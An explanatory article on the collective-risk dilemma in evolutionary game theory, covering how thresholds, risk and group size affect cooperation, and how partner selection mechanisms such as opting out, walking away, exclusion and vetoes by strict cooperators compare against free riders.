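# Choosing partners under collective risk: when selective cooperators outcompete free riders

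## The collective-risk dilemma and its free riders

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group escapes a loss only if enough of its members make a sacrifice, but each member would rather leave the sacrifice to others. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, treat it as a simple model of problems such as climate change, vaccination and group hunting. Climate policy is the usual example. Cutting emissions costs a country money, every country benefits from a stable climate, and the cuts achieve little unless enough countries make them.

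Cooperators contribute to the group, while free riders (called defectors in most papers) share in its success without contributing. Since anyone can free ride and keep their contribution, researchers want to know how cooperation could become common and stay common. One possible answer they have explored is that cooperators refuse to join groups with known free riders. To judge what refusal adds, we need to know what happens in the game when nobody can refuse.

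### The game

A group has N members, and each of them either pays a cost c or does not. If at least M members pay, the group succeeds and every member receives a benefit b, including those who paid nothing. If fewer than M pay, the group fails and every member suffers a penalty p. Cooperators in a failed group do not get their payment back. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020), in *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas*, use the game in this form. In one of their examples groups have eight members and need five cooperators, the benefit is 10, and the cost and the penalty are 2 each. A player's payoff then depends on how many of the seven others pay:

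| Others who pay | Payoff of a cooperator | Payoff of a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | −4 | −2 |
| exactly 4 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 10 |

A player's own payment changes the group's outcome only in the middle row, where exactly four others pay and the player is pivotal. With three or fewer others paying, the group fails whether or not the player pays, and with five or more it succeeds either way, so in both cases the player who pays simply loses 2.

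The middle row separates this game from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a conflict between private and common interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The linear public goods game extends this conflict to larger groups. Every contribution adds the same amount to a pot that all members share equally, and the contributor's own share of that amount is smaller than her contribution. A player therefore does better by free riding, however many others contribute. In the collective-risk dilemma, however, a pivotal player who cares only about herself should contribute, because 8 is better than −2.

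The stag hunt is closer to the collective-risk dilemma. Hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to go for the stag wants to join them, so the only difficulty is trust. The collective-risk dilemma shares this difficulty, since a contribution to a failing group is wasted, but it adds a temptation to free ride. As long as M is smaller than N, a group can succeed with a few free riders, and everyone would like to be one. If success needs a fair share from every member, that temptation disappears and the game is very like a stag hunt. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, analysed such a case, in which two players could reach the target if each gave half of their endowment. Once the risk of losing everything after a failure exceeded one half, populations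 settled either on everybody giving a fair share or on nobody giving anything, depending on where they began. Even at high risk, roughly a quarter of the random starting populations ended with nobody giving.

### The experiment that introduced it

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced the game as an experiment with real money. A later study that repeated part of it, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes the design. Each member of a six-person group received 40 euros and put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The target was 120 euros, so a fair share was 20 euros per person. The experimenters would spend the 120 euros on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group reached the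 target, members kept whatever they had not contributed. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the condition.

Most groups missed the target. Even under the highest risk, 90 percent, only about half reached it.

Whether failure leaves a group worse off depends on the risk in each of the three conditions. If everyone gives the fair share, each player keeps a certain 20 euros. If nobody gives anything, each player has 40 euros but may lose it, so the average payoff is 36 euros when the risk is 10 percent, 20 euros when it is 50 percent and 4 euros when it is 90 percent. At the lowest risk, then, a group does better on average by giving nothing. Failure needs explaining in the 90 percent condition, because every member of a failing group would have been far better off, on average, in a successful one.

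Hilbe and colleagues point out that people in the high-risk groups tended to delay their contributions until the second half of the game, and they give two possible reasons. Some players may have been waiting for others to pay, while others may have feared that early contributions would be wasted if the group was going to fail. The first reason appears in the bottom row of the payoff table and the second in the top row, but observing the payments alone does not distinguish between them.

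Later experiments kept the same basic design but lasted longer. In two experiments run in Spain in 2018 and 2020, groups of six played one round a day for 28 days, and the target was again half of the group's endowment. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* revisits the data from both experiments.

### How strategies spread by imitation

A perfectly rational player facing the game once, in a group that mixes both kinds, sees that free riders always earn more than the cooperators beside them. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, argue that this reasoning leaves out what happens in the population as a whole, where people revise their behaviour over time and take their cue from others who do well. They therefore studied the game with evolutionary game theory, which follows the spread of strategies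 instead of the reasoning of single players. (Francisco Santos, of this pair, is also a co-author of the 2020 paper, whose first author is Fernando Santos.)

Strategies spread by imitation. Players meet in many randomly drawn groups, and each strategy earns an average payoff. One player then compares her payoff with that of another player picked at random, and is more likely to copy that player's strategy the more it earns relative to her own. In the version of Santos and colleagues, she copies someone who earns the same with a probability of one half, and someone who earns 2 more with a probability of about 88 percent. She sometimes mistakenly copies a strategy that earns less. Once in a hundred revisions, she ignores payoffs and tries a strategy at random, which keeps any strategy from vanishing for good.

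Two kinds of graph summarise such a process. A gradient of selection gives, for each possible number of cooperators, the probability that the number will next rise by one minus the probability that it will next fall by one. Cooperation tends to grow where the gradient is positive and shrink where it is negative, and the population is in balance where the gradient crosses zero. A stationary distribution gives the share of time that the population spends at each number of cooperators over a very long run. This distribution can differ from what the gradient alone would lead one to expect, because a chance series of mistakes may move the population in the less likely direction.

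### When paying is worth it

Suppose that the population is large, that groups form at random, and that a share x of the population cooperates. A player finds herself with N − 1 others, each of whom cooperates with probability x. Paying costs her c in every case. It brings her something only if exactly M − 1 of the others pay, and then it turns the penalty p into the benefit b, an improvement of b + p. Cooperating therefore earns more than free riding when

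(b + p) × (chance that exactly M − 1 others cooperate) > c.

By the binomial formula, the chance that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members pay is C(N − 1, M − 1) × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(N−M), where C(N − 1, M − 1) counts the ways to choose who pays. Santos and Pacheco derived the condition in a slightly different form. In their game, a failing group loses its endowment with probability r, the risk, so the expected difference between success and failure is r times the endowment instead of b + p. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the same form in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*.

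With eight members, a threshold of five, a benefit of 10 and a cost and penalty of 2, the condition becomes 12 × 35 × x⁴(1 − x)³ > 2. The left side is small when cooperators are rare, rises to a peak, and falls again as they become common:

| Share of cooperators | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain from paying 2 | Cooperation then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.03 | shrinks |
| 37% | 17% | 2.00 | is in unstable balance |
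| 57% | 29% | 3.53 | grows |
| 76% | 17% | 2.00 | is in stable balance |
| 90% | 2% | 0.28 | shrinks |

The two sides are equal at x ≈ 0.373 and x ≈ 0.755. The lower value is a tipping point. A population with slightly fewer cooperators loses them all, because too many groups fall short of five for paying to be worthwhile, while a population with slightly more gains further cooperators. The upper value is stable. If cooperators become more common, most groups have more payers than they need, so free riding earns more and spreads. If they become less common, a player is pivotal often enough that paying earns more.

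At the stable mixture, about 89 percent of groups succeed, and cooperators and free riders both earn about 7.2 on average. Everyone would earn 8 if all contributed and −2 if nobody did. Free riders lower the average payoff because about one group in nine contains too many of them to succeed.

Unconditional cooperators, who join any group, face an obstacle both when they are rare and when they are common. A handful of them in a population of free riders almost never find four others in the same group, so they contribute for nothing and disappear through imitation. When they are common, they still can never eliminate free riders, because a lone free rider among cooperators collects 10 while each cooperator collects 8. Santos and colleagues computed the gradient for these numbers in a population of 100 and also found that unconditional cooperators could not invade a population of free riders.

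Chance can help a small population overcome the first obstacle. Santos and Pacheco studied 50 players in groups of six with a threshold of three contributors, where contributing cost a tenth of the endowment. At high risk, the population spent most of its time with cooperators in the majority, whatever its starting point, because random errors carried it over the tipping point. Their formula puts the tipping point in that game near 12 percent, or about six of the 50 players, when failure means certain loss, and a few errors in a row are enough to produce six cooperators. In a population of 100 with a tipping point near 37 percent, errors would have to produce about 37 cooperators while imitation kept reducing their number.

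### Risk, thresholds and group size

A higher risk helps cooperation because it raises the expected loss that a pivotal payment prevents. Santos and Pacheco found that without any risk, cooperators die out from every starting point. As the risk grows, nothing changes at first. Then the two balance points appear together and move apart, so the tipping point falls and the stable share of cooperators rises. The outcome depends on the cost relative to the risk. In their groups of six with a threshold of three, where paying takes a tenth of the endowment, the balance points exist only if the risk is above about 29 percent. In the game with eight members, the corresponding limit is on the cost. If the cost is above 3.53, the peak of the expected gain, cooperation shrinks from every starting share.

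A stricter threshold makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once it has started. If groups of eight need six cooperators instead of five, with everything else the same, the tipping point rises from 37 to 50 percent and the stable share from 76 to 88 percent.

Santos and Pacheco found that larger groups are worse for cooperation, whether the threshold stays at two cooperators or grows to half of the group. Again, this is because a player in a larger group is less likely to be pivotal. The chance of being pivotal can reach 44 percent in a group of four that needs two cooperators, but it never exceeds 12 percent in a group of 48 that needs 24, so players there have reason to contribute only if the contribution is small or the risk is high. Groups of mixed size did better than groups of one size. The stable share of cooperators rose when some players belonged to many groups and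 others to few, as in real networks of alliances.

Santos and Pacheco concluded that several agreements among small groups of countries may do more for the climate than one world summit. This conclusion relies on their model's assumption that each small group can secure its own success, but a region that meets its emissions target still shares an atmosphere with the regions that miss theirs.

### If the threshold is blurred or the risk moves

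All of this depends on a sharp step between failure and success, which makes a single contribution matter. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, let the risk decline gradually as contributions rose. When it fell in a straight line, from certain loss with no contributions to no risk with full contributions, two players ended up giving a third of their endowments each, although both would have done best if each had given half. In larger groups, contributions shrank roughly in proportion to the number of players. When the decline was steep enough to resemble a step, contributions stayed near that step for any number of players.

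Cooperation also depends on players knowing where the threshold is. In the experiments behind *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew the position of a dangerous threshold almost always avoided crossing it, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. When the position itself was uncertain, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the position is the more troubling kind when applying the model to a real danger, because people facing a new risk seldom know how many contributors will be enough.

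Uncertainty about the size of the risk seems less harmful. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, drew the risk at random for each interaction, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For plain cooperators and free riders, this is equivalent to a fixed risk of one half, because their expected payoffs depend only on the average risk. The study added a third type of player, who pays a fee to learn the risk and cooperates only if it exceeds the level she tolerates. Selection favoured this type when the fee was low and the tolerance moderate. With a low tolerance, her presence raised cooperation and the share of successful groups above the levels that plain cooperators and free riders reached by themselves, but with a high tolerance it pushed both below those levels, because she then often free rode.

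In other models, the risk depends on what people do. Liu and colleagues let free riding raise it and cooperation lower it. Some populations then settled into a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders. Others cycled, as cooperation reduced the risk, the lower risk encouraged free riding, and free riding raised the risk again. In their examples, cooperation collapsed from every starting point if free riding raised the risk too slowly. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) added a cost of cooperating that also rises with free riding and with risk. Its examples used groups of eight and a threshold of five. Some settings produced stable mixtures, and in the cases compared, more starting points led to these than to everybody free riding. Yet universal free riding, with risk and cost at their highest, was stable for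 every setting. A few scattered cooperators cannot escape this state because, even at the highest risk, their contributions almost never decide whether a group reaches the threshold.

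## What partner selection is, and how it differs from punishment and reciprocity

In the game described so far, groups form at random, and a player decides only whether to contribute. Partner selection gives her some control over who is in the group with her. She may pick its members, turn some away, leave, or refuse to join, as the strict cooperator does when she knows that a free rider is in the group. She can be selective in this way and still contribute in every group she joins.

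### Whom to play with and how to play

Biologists distinguish partner choice from partner control, in which a player responds to her partners by changing how she treats them. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, isolated partner choice in a simulation. Individuals could compare groups by how cooperative their members had been and move to the one they preferred, but they could not adjust their own cooperation in response to that of others, so any rise in cooperation had to come from partner choice.

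Reciprocity is a kind of partner control. A reciprocator contributes as long as others do and stops when they free ride. This can work well between two people, but in a larger group she cannot withhold her contribution from the free riders alone. As Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) point out in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, she also punishes the cooperators. In a collective-risk dilemma, she may make the whole group miss its threshold. If exactly five of eight members pay and five are needed, a reciprocator who stops paying in protest at the three free riders cuts the payoff of the other four cooperators from 8 to −4, and her own from 8 to −2.

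A punisher gives up some of their own payoff to reduce a particular free rider's payoff, but the free rider stays in the group and keeps her share of the benefit. The 2022 paper *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* contrasts traditional punishment, which imposes a fixed fine, with exclusion, which denies the free rider any benefit. Some researchers class exclusion as punishment because it harms the free rider, but it is also a form of partner selection because it changes who belongs to the group.

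Opting out of every group, whoever is in it, is a borderline case of partner selection. Someone who does this chooses no partners, but she makes the groups smaller for everyone else, which is enough to revive cooperation in some games.

### Assortment

All these ways of changing the company matter because they can produce assortment, meaning that cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would bring about. Hauert and colleagues illustrate its effect with ten cooperators and ten free riders, divided into two groups of ten. Each cooperator puts one dollar into her group's pot, the pot grows fivefold, and all ten members share it equally. The last row of the table is their example, and the other two apply the same rules to weaker sorting:

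| Cooperators in the two groups | Average profit of a cooperator | Average profit of a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 7 and 3 | $1.90 | $2.10 |
| 8 and 2 | $2.40 | $1.60 |

Within each group, a free rider earns a dollar more than a cooperator. But in the last row, cooperators earn more on average, because most of them are in the rich group and most free riders are in the poor one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

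The ten contributions produce 50 dollars in every row, and only the division changes. Cooperators receive 25 dollars when the groups are evenly mixed, 29 with the weaker sorting and 34 with the stronger. Because they have paid 10 dollars, they need more than 30 to come out ahead of the free riders. Cooperation therefore spreads when assortment gives cooperators enough of the benefit they produce. A little sorting may not be enough, as in the middle row.

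The principle also holds with a threshold. Suppose that cooperators are very rare in the population playing the eight-person game, but each of a cooperator's seven companions cooperates with a certain probability, independently of the rest. She earns 8 if at least four of them cooperate and −4 if not. Free riders, who meet almost nobody but each other, earn −2. The cooperator does better than free riders if her group succeeds more than one time in six, which requires each companion to cooperate with a probability of about 33 percent. Under random mixing, a companion's probability of cooperating would be close to zero.

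Assortment can occur without choice. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues recall an older distinction between populations in which players with the same strategy are more likely to meet and populations in which cooperators actively select each other. Commitments made before play can also sort people. The models below differ mainly in what a player must know and what she can do with that knowledge.

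### Staying out

The least informed players are the "loners" in Hauert and colleagues' model, where a few people at a time are invited to play a public goods game. Cooperators and free riders accept, while loners decline and take a small, safe income, their outside option. Free riders are anonymous, and because everyone's strategy is set before the group forms, nobody can react to who else is in it.

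In one version of the model, five people are invited to play, each contribution of 1 triples in value, and those who decline, called loners, earn 1. If all five play, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the 3 units her contribution produces, so free riding pays better. As free riders spread, playing becomes worse than staying out, and loners take over. The few people who still accept then play in small groups. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 units from her own contribution, so contributing pays better whatever the other player does. She earns 2 rather than 1.5 if the other player contributes, and 0.5 rather than 0 if the other player free rides. Christoph Hauert's EvoLudo page *Volunteering in Public Goods games* states the general condition that cooperation pays once the typical group is smaller than the factor by which contributions grow. Cooperators then multiply, participation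 becomes attractive again, groups grow, and free riders return.

With a growth factor of 2 or less, cooperation appears only in short bursts between long periods in which nearly everyone is a loner. With a higher factor, cooperators, free riders and loners rise and fall in endless cycles. Over a full cycle, each strategy earns on average what a loner earns. The option to stay out thus prevents universal free riding, but in the long run people do no better than they would without the game.

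Results differ when players interact only with neighbours on a grid. With an outside option of 1, cooperators survived whenever the growth factor was above 2, whereas they needed a factor of about 3.9 when everyone had to play. At low growth factors, though, the average payoff fell below a loner's income, so the population would have been better off without the game.

This mechanism works poorly in a collective-risk dilemma because it needs small groups to be productive. If success takes five contributors, a group of four fails even when everyone contributes. In a group of exactly five, no member is tempted to free ride if the others contribute, because the group would then fail. Loners could therefore help by shrinking groups from eight to five, but not below five.

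### Leaving a bad group

Someone who can move between groups needs only slightly more information than a loner. Aktipis (2011), in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, simulated individuals who played a public goods game and followed a "Walk Away" rule, staying in groups that gave them high returns and leaving those that gave low ones. They did not need to recognise free riders or remember anyone. Cooperators raise their group's returns, so groups with many cooperators stay together, while groups full of free riders break up.

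Cooperators had the advantage when individuals demanded high returns before they would stay, and so tolerated few free riders. High demands caused a lot of movement at first and little later, presumably because people in a good group have no reason to leave. *Principles of cooperation across systems* compares the rule to how animals forage, staying where food is plentiful and leaving where it is not, and notes that it can enable cooperation to take over a population of defectors. Even cruder movement may be enough. In the model of *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, groups sorted themselves although individuals knew nothing of each other's traits and had no active preference among groups.

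Free riders can also leave their groups. Ashlock and colleagues cite earlier work in which defectors moved between isolated patches, exploiting each one and leaving before they were ostracized. *Mobility and Cooperation* describes similar behavior in the laboratory, where cooperative participants continually moved away from less cooperative ones, who tried to follow them. Walking away therefore works best for cooperators if good groups are hard to enter or free riders are slow to find them.

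A threshold makes the rule less informative. In an ordinary public goods game, each additional free rider lowers the returns, so members can tell from their payoffs that something is wrong. In the eight-person game, a cooperator earns 8 if the group contains three or fewer free riders and −4 if it contains four or more. She can therefore tell from her payoff that a group has failed, but not whether a successful group contains free riders.

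### Expelling free riders

A cooperator who can identify free riders may be able to expel them instead of leaving the group. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) studied "excluders", who contribute to a public goods game and give up some of their payoff for each free rider they expel. The expulsion happens before the group shares its proceeds, so expelled free riders get nothing.

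Consider a single excluder among four free riders, with contributions of 1 that triple in value. If she only contributed, she would get back 0.6 and lose 0.4. By expelling all four, she keeps the whole 3 units and gains 2, minus the four fees. The free riders earn nothing, so she does better than they do if each expulsion costs less than 0.5. In general, excluders can spread from the smallest beginnings if the fee is below

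contribution × (growth factor − 1) ÷ (group size − 1).

With a higher fee, excluders outcompete free riders only once they make up a large enough share of the population. At a fee of 1, for example, that share is half.

A lone punisher in the same position makes no such gain. She loses 0.4 on her contribution and also pays to impose four fines, yet she has no effect on nearly all the free riders in the population because they never meet her. Punishers can defend cooperation where they are already common, but they cannot establish it. When punishers and excluders compete in the same population at equal cost, excluders come to outnumber punishers.

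Exclusion can protect an established population of excluders even when it is unreliable. A free rider who escapes expulsion in a group with four excluders earns 2.4, while members of a population of excluders earn 2 each. But the free rider has to escape all four, so by Sasaki and Uchida's formula, free riders earn less than excluders on average once each attempt at expulsion succeeds with a probability above about 4.5 percent. It is harder for excluders to become established. If each can expel only one person, a lone excluder among four free riders still shares her 3 units with three of them. She gets back 0.75, which is less than she put in, and her strategy cannot spread.

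Costly expulsion may even help cooperators if players with the same strategy already meet each other more often (assortment). Under this condition, Wang and Perc (2021) found in *Bilateral costly expulsions resolve the public goods dilemma* that higher expulsion costs improved cooperators' payoffs relative to defectors'.

Exclusion is attractive in these models largely because it divides a fixed pot among fewer people. In a collective-risk dilemma, every member of a successful group receives 10 no matter how many others do, so expelling a free rider brings no immediate gain. It helps the remaining members only if a cooperator takes the vacant place and helps the group reach its threshold, or if losing the benefit makes free riding less attractive in future. The group must also be able to withhold the benefit, which is possible with meat from a hunt but not with a stable climate.

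### Dropping and replacing links

People often deal with each other in pairs and let some relationships lapse sooner than others. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak modelled this in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* as a network whose links form and break at rates that depend on who they connect. Each linked pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator gives her partner a benefit larger than what she gives up, and a free rider gives nothing.

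In one of their examples the cost is 0.5 and the benefit is 1. Cooperators and free riders are equally eager to form links, but a link between a cooperator and a free rider breaks eight times as fast as one between two cooperators. If links change much faster than strategies, only the proportion of time for which each kind of link exists matters:

| Player and partner | Payoff while linked | Share of time linked | Average payoff |
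|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 0.5 | 62% | 0.31 |
| Cooperator with free rider | −0.5 | 17% | −0.08 |
| Free rider with cooperator | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Free rider with free rider | 0 | 33% | 0 |

While linked to a cooperator, a free rider gains more than a cooperator would, but she is linked to one so seldom that she gains less on average, 0.17 against 0.31. The prisoner's dilemma has in effect become a coordination game, in which cooperating is best if enough others cooperate. The tipping point is a little above one third cooperators. Below it, cooperators have too few good partners to make up for what they lose to free riders.

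Pacheco and colleagues measure assortment by subtracting the second percentage in the table from the first, then dividing the result by the first. Here that gives (62 − 17) ÷ 62, or about 0.73. The game changes as described if this number exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, here 0.5. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals help their relatives. It depends on how fast links change. If strategies change much faster than links, and everyone starts out linked to everyone else, selection never favours cooperators.

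They also applied the model to the snowdrift game, which is closer to the collective-risk dilemma. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both get home if either of them shovels, as in a group of two with a threshold of one. If both shovel, they share the work. Under random mixing in a large population, cooperators and free riders coexist. With selective links, cooperators can take over entirely. For the same cost and benefit, this takes only half as much assortment as it takes to change the prisoner's dilemma, because contributing in the snowdrift game is sometimes the better choice even without partner selection.

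### Learning whom to hunt with

Pacheco and colleagues set the rates at which links break, whereas Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, had players find good partners by trial and error in a three-player stag hunt. Every day each hunter picks two companions. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the companions hunt. A stag hunter earns 4 if both companions also hunt stag, and otherwise nothing. Hunters never switch between stag and hare, so they learn only whom to pick. They become more likely to pick companions with whom they have earned something, and the influence of past earnings fades at a fixed rate.

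Stag hunters found each other quickly. With six stag hunters and six hare hunters, and the influence of past rounds fading by half each round, the chance that a stag hunter would visit a hare hunter usually fell below half a percent within 25 rounds, and it did so within 50 rounds in all 1,000 runs. When the influence faded by only 0.1 percent each round, 200 rounds were enough. A stag hunter learns to avoid hare hunters without having to know why a hunt failed, because visiting them never earns her anything.

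Hare hunters sorted themselves less well. At the fastest rate of forgetting, at least one of them was still hunting with stag hunters after 10,000 rounds in 384 of the 1,000 runs, because a chance series of similar choices had fixed her habit before she had learned much about anyone else. When a tenth of the past faded each round, this never happened.

Stag hunters can separate easily partly because hare hunters, who earn 3 with any partner, have no reason to seek them out. Free riders do have a strong reason to seek out cooperators, so cooperators who want to avoid them must be able to refuse their invitations as well as choose not to invite them.

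### When being choosy pays

Choosiness can itself spread or disappear. Turning down a partner takes time and may mean losing a payoff, so it is worthwhile only if the next partner may be better. If everyone is equally cooperative, a choosy player bears these losses but ends up with the same kind of partner as everyone else. Ecoffet and colleagues, citing work by John McNamara and Olof Leimar, therefore gave each individual in their simulation a small random deviation in how much she cooperated. Without this variation, nothing would have favoured choosiness. Choosiness can also undermine itself, because it becomes less useful as it removes poor partners.

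Variation among partners is not enough to sustain cooperation if individuals have nowhere else to go. Ecoffet and colleagues cite many models in which individuals need only a partner to cooperate, including *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, a 2008 paper by McNamara and others. In such models, partner choice promotes cooperation under a fairly wide range of conditions. In Ecoffet and colleagues' own simulation, partners also needed a patch of resources to work on. A self-interested individual would invest 5 units of effort, although 10 would have been best for everyone on the patch. With 100 individuals and patches best suited to two, investment rose above the selfish level only if there were at least 50 patches. With fewer, every patch was overcrowded, and nobody gained by attracting more partners. Cooperation also fell when moving reduced an individual's payoff.

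Group size mattered just as much. When a patch suited three or more people, cooperation beyond self-interest never evolved, because one person's effort barely changed how attractive the group was. This is discouraging for a dilemma with groups of eight, but the payoffs in that study rose smoothly with effort. In a group with a threshold, one more cooperator can decide the outcome, which gives others a much stronger reason to want her as a partner.

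Populations can also become too choosy. Ashlock and colleagues simulated 30 players who repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. Each player kept a running estimate of her expected payoff from playing with each of the others, made an offer to the most promising one, and refused anyone whose estimate fell below her tolerance. Most populations came to cooperate almost fully. But when players were intolerant, or when refusal and isolation reduced payoffs only slightly, some populations became what the researchers called wallflowers, with everyone refusing everyone else and nobody playing. Being able to refuse with little loss protects cooperators from exploitation, but it also makes it easier to give up on partners who might have cooperated later.

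### Who pays for exclusion

Expelling a free rider helps everyone left in the group, including those who did nothing to expel her. Exclusion is therefore a public good, and cooperators who leave it to others are second-order free riders. The American Institute of Physics notes in *Excluding selfish people results in more overall cooperation* (2022) that free riders ought to be excluded, but no individual wants to be the excluder. If cooperators who never exclude earn more than those who do, they will replace the excluders, and ordinary free riders will then return.

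In Sasaki and Uchida's model, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same payoff when there are no free riders. Whenever a few free riders appear by mistake, punishers give up some of their payoff to fine them, and plain cooperators do not. Each small outbreak of free riding therefore leaves fewer punishers, until too few remain to stop the next one.

Excluders avoid this fate because they benefit from paying to expel free riders. An excluder always shares the proceeds with contributors alone, while a plain cooperator sometimes lands in a group with free riders and no excluder, especially when excluders are rare. In groups of five with contributions that triple, and a fee of 0.1 per expulsion, the equations of Sasaki and Uchida imply that excluders gain on plain cooperators until they make up about 45 percent of the population. Above that share, plain cooperators are protected so often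 that they save more in fees than they lose to free riders. Free riders can spread among the contributors only if the share of excluders falls below about 4.5 percent, a tenth of that level. This defence requires a few free riders to keep appearing, because without them excluders have no advantage over plain cooperators.

Excluders could also expel cooperators who fail to exclude free riders. In preliminary simulations by Sasaki and Uchida, this was often redundant, as ordinary excluders and plain cooperators displaced the stricter players. In a model by Wang and Perc that the American Institute of Physics describes, excluders act across groups instead of only within their own. Cooperation could then emerge even when it was initially rare, and it persisted through cycles among free riders, plain cooperators and excluders.

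Free riders can also be excluders. *Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2026) added free riders who give up some of their payoff to expel other free riders. These hypocrites always earn less than excluders who contribute, and they cannot last. But while they are present, they make plain free riding less secure and can move the population towards cooperation backed by exclusion.

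The replies are weakest where free riders are hard to detect. Sasaki and Uchida assume that detecting one takes little or no effort, which is plausible for a team whose members can see each other work. If excluders must put effort into keeping watch even when there is nobody to expel, plain cooperators get higher payoffs than excluders in a population without free riders. Excluders then dwindle, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Sasaki and Uchida compare the problem to hosting a potluck party, a chore that people share by taking turns.

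## Always refusing free riders

An excluder gives up part of her payoff for every free rider she expels. A strict cooperator refuses to join any group that contains a known free rider, so she gives up only her contribution. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) tested this strategy in the collective-risk dilemma in *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas*. They expected it to suit a self-interested individual well, and against free riders alone, strict cooperators never fall behind. But they also turn down many groups that would have succeeded, and they lose their advantage when some cooperators are less choosy.

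### The veto rule

In the model, eight players meet at random, and each accepts or declines the group after learning who the others are. Free riders and unconditional cooperators accept every group. Strict cooperators accept only if all the others cooperate. The game takes place only if all eight accept. Otherwise the group dissolves and everyone receives zero, so a single strict cooperator can veto any group that contains a free rider.

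People who stay out get zero, which is a fairly good result because members of a failed group lose 2 or 4. The model therefore assumes that staying out lets people escape the danger. It also assumes that players recognise each other's strategies, which in practice would require public reputations or earlier dealings.

A veto blocks the whole group, whereas expulsion removes only the free rider. A group of seven strict cooperators and one free rider would succeed, with two more contributors than it needs, and each cooperator would earn 8. Under the veto rule they all earn zero, because the cooperators can't replace the free rider or carry on without her.

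Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated a public goods game with a milder unanimity rule, under which only the rejected candidate stays out. Cooperation lasted when a candidate needed every member's consent, but not when groups were open to all and people could only decide whether to take part themselves. Strict cooperators can both refuse others and decline to take part, but whenever they keep a free rider out, they also keep themselves out.

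### Strict cooperators against free riders

Suppose that the population contains only strict cooperators and free riders. Any group that includes both dissolves, so only two kinds of group ever play. A group of strict cooperators always succeeds, and each member earns b − c. A group of free riders always fails, and each member loses p. The average payoffs, counting every dissolved group as zero, are therefore

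strict cooperator: (b − c) × (chance that all N − 1 others are strict cooperators)

free rider: −p × (chance that all N − 1 others are free riders).

If strict cooperators make up a share x of a large population, a strict cooperator finds N − 1 others like her with probability x^(N−1), and a free rider finds N − 1 other free riders with probability (1 − x)^(N−1). These probabilities differ slightly in a population of 100 because a player cannot meet herself. With k strict cooperators, one of them finds seven others like her with probability C(k − 1, 7) ÷ C(99, 7), and a free rider finds seven other free riders with probability C(99 − k, 7) ÷ C(99, 7).

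A strict cooperator's payoff is never negative and a free rider's is never positive, so strict cooperators always do at least as well as free riders, whatever their share of the population. They therefore have no tipping point to reach, whereas unconditional cooperators in the same game needed a share of about 37 percent before they could spread.

The threshold M does not appear in either formula. Strict cooperators in effect raise it to N, since they play only when everyone contributes. This makes the game resemble a stag hunt without the usual risk, because a strict cooperator who fails to find seven partners contributes nothing.

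The payoffs below are for a population of 100, with a benefit of 10 and a cost and penalty of 2 each. The last column applies the imitation rule described earlier.

| Strict cooperators | Payoff of a strict cooperator | Payoff of a free rider | Chance that a free rider copies a strict cooperator when comparing payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.86 | 87% |
| 20 | almost 0 | −0.39 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 51% |
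| 80 | 1.56 | almost 0 | 83% |
| 95 | 5.50 | 0 | over 99% |

When strict cooperators are rare, they succeed by staying out of groups, like the loners of Hauert and colleagues, rather than by cooperating. A lone strict cooperator vetoes every group she is drawn into and earns zero, while free riders are usually in groups without her and lose 2 each time. With fewer than eight strict cooperators, no group of them can form, and even with 20, one of them is drawn with seven others only about three times in a million. Without a penalty for failure, strict cooperators would have almost no lead until they were common.

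The strict cooperators' early lead shrinks as they spread. Each veto also spares the free riders in the group a loss, so with 20 strict cooperators in the population, the average free rider loses only 0.39 instead of 2. With 50 players of each kind, more than 99 percent of groups dissolve, and both strategies earn close to zero. The gap is narrowest at 45 strict cooperators, where they earn only 0.04 more than free riders. At that point, imitation adds a net one strict cooperator about every 180 revisions, compared with about every ten revisions when there are 80.

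Chance largely determines what happens in this middle range, and the number of strict cooperators may fall for a while. But the range has no threshold past which their decline becomes irreversible. If strict cooperators become rarer, free riders meet each other more often and the penalties return, so the strict cooperators' lead grows again.

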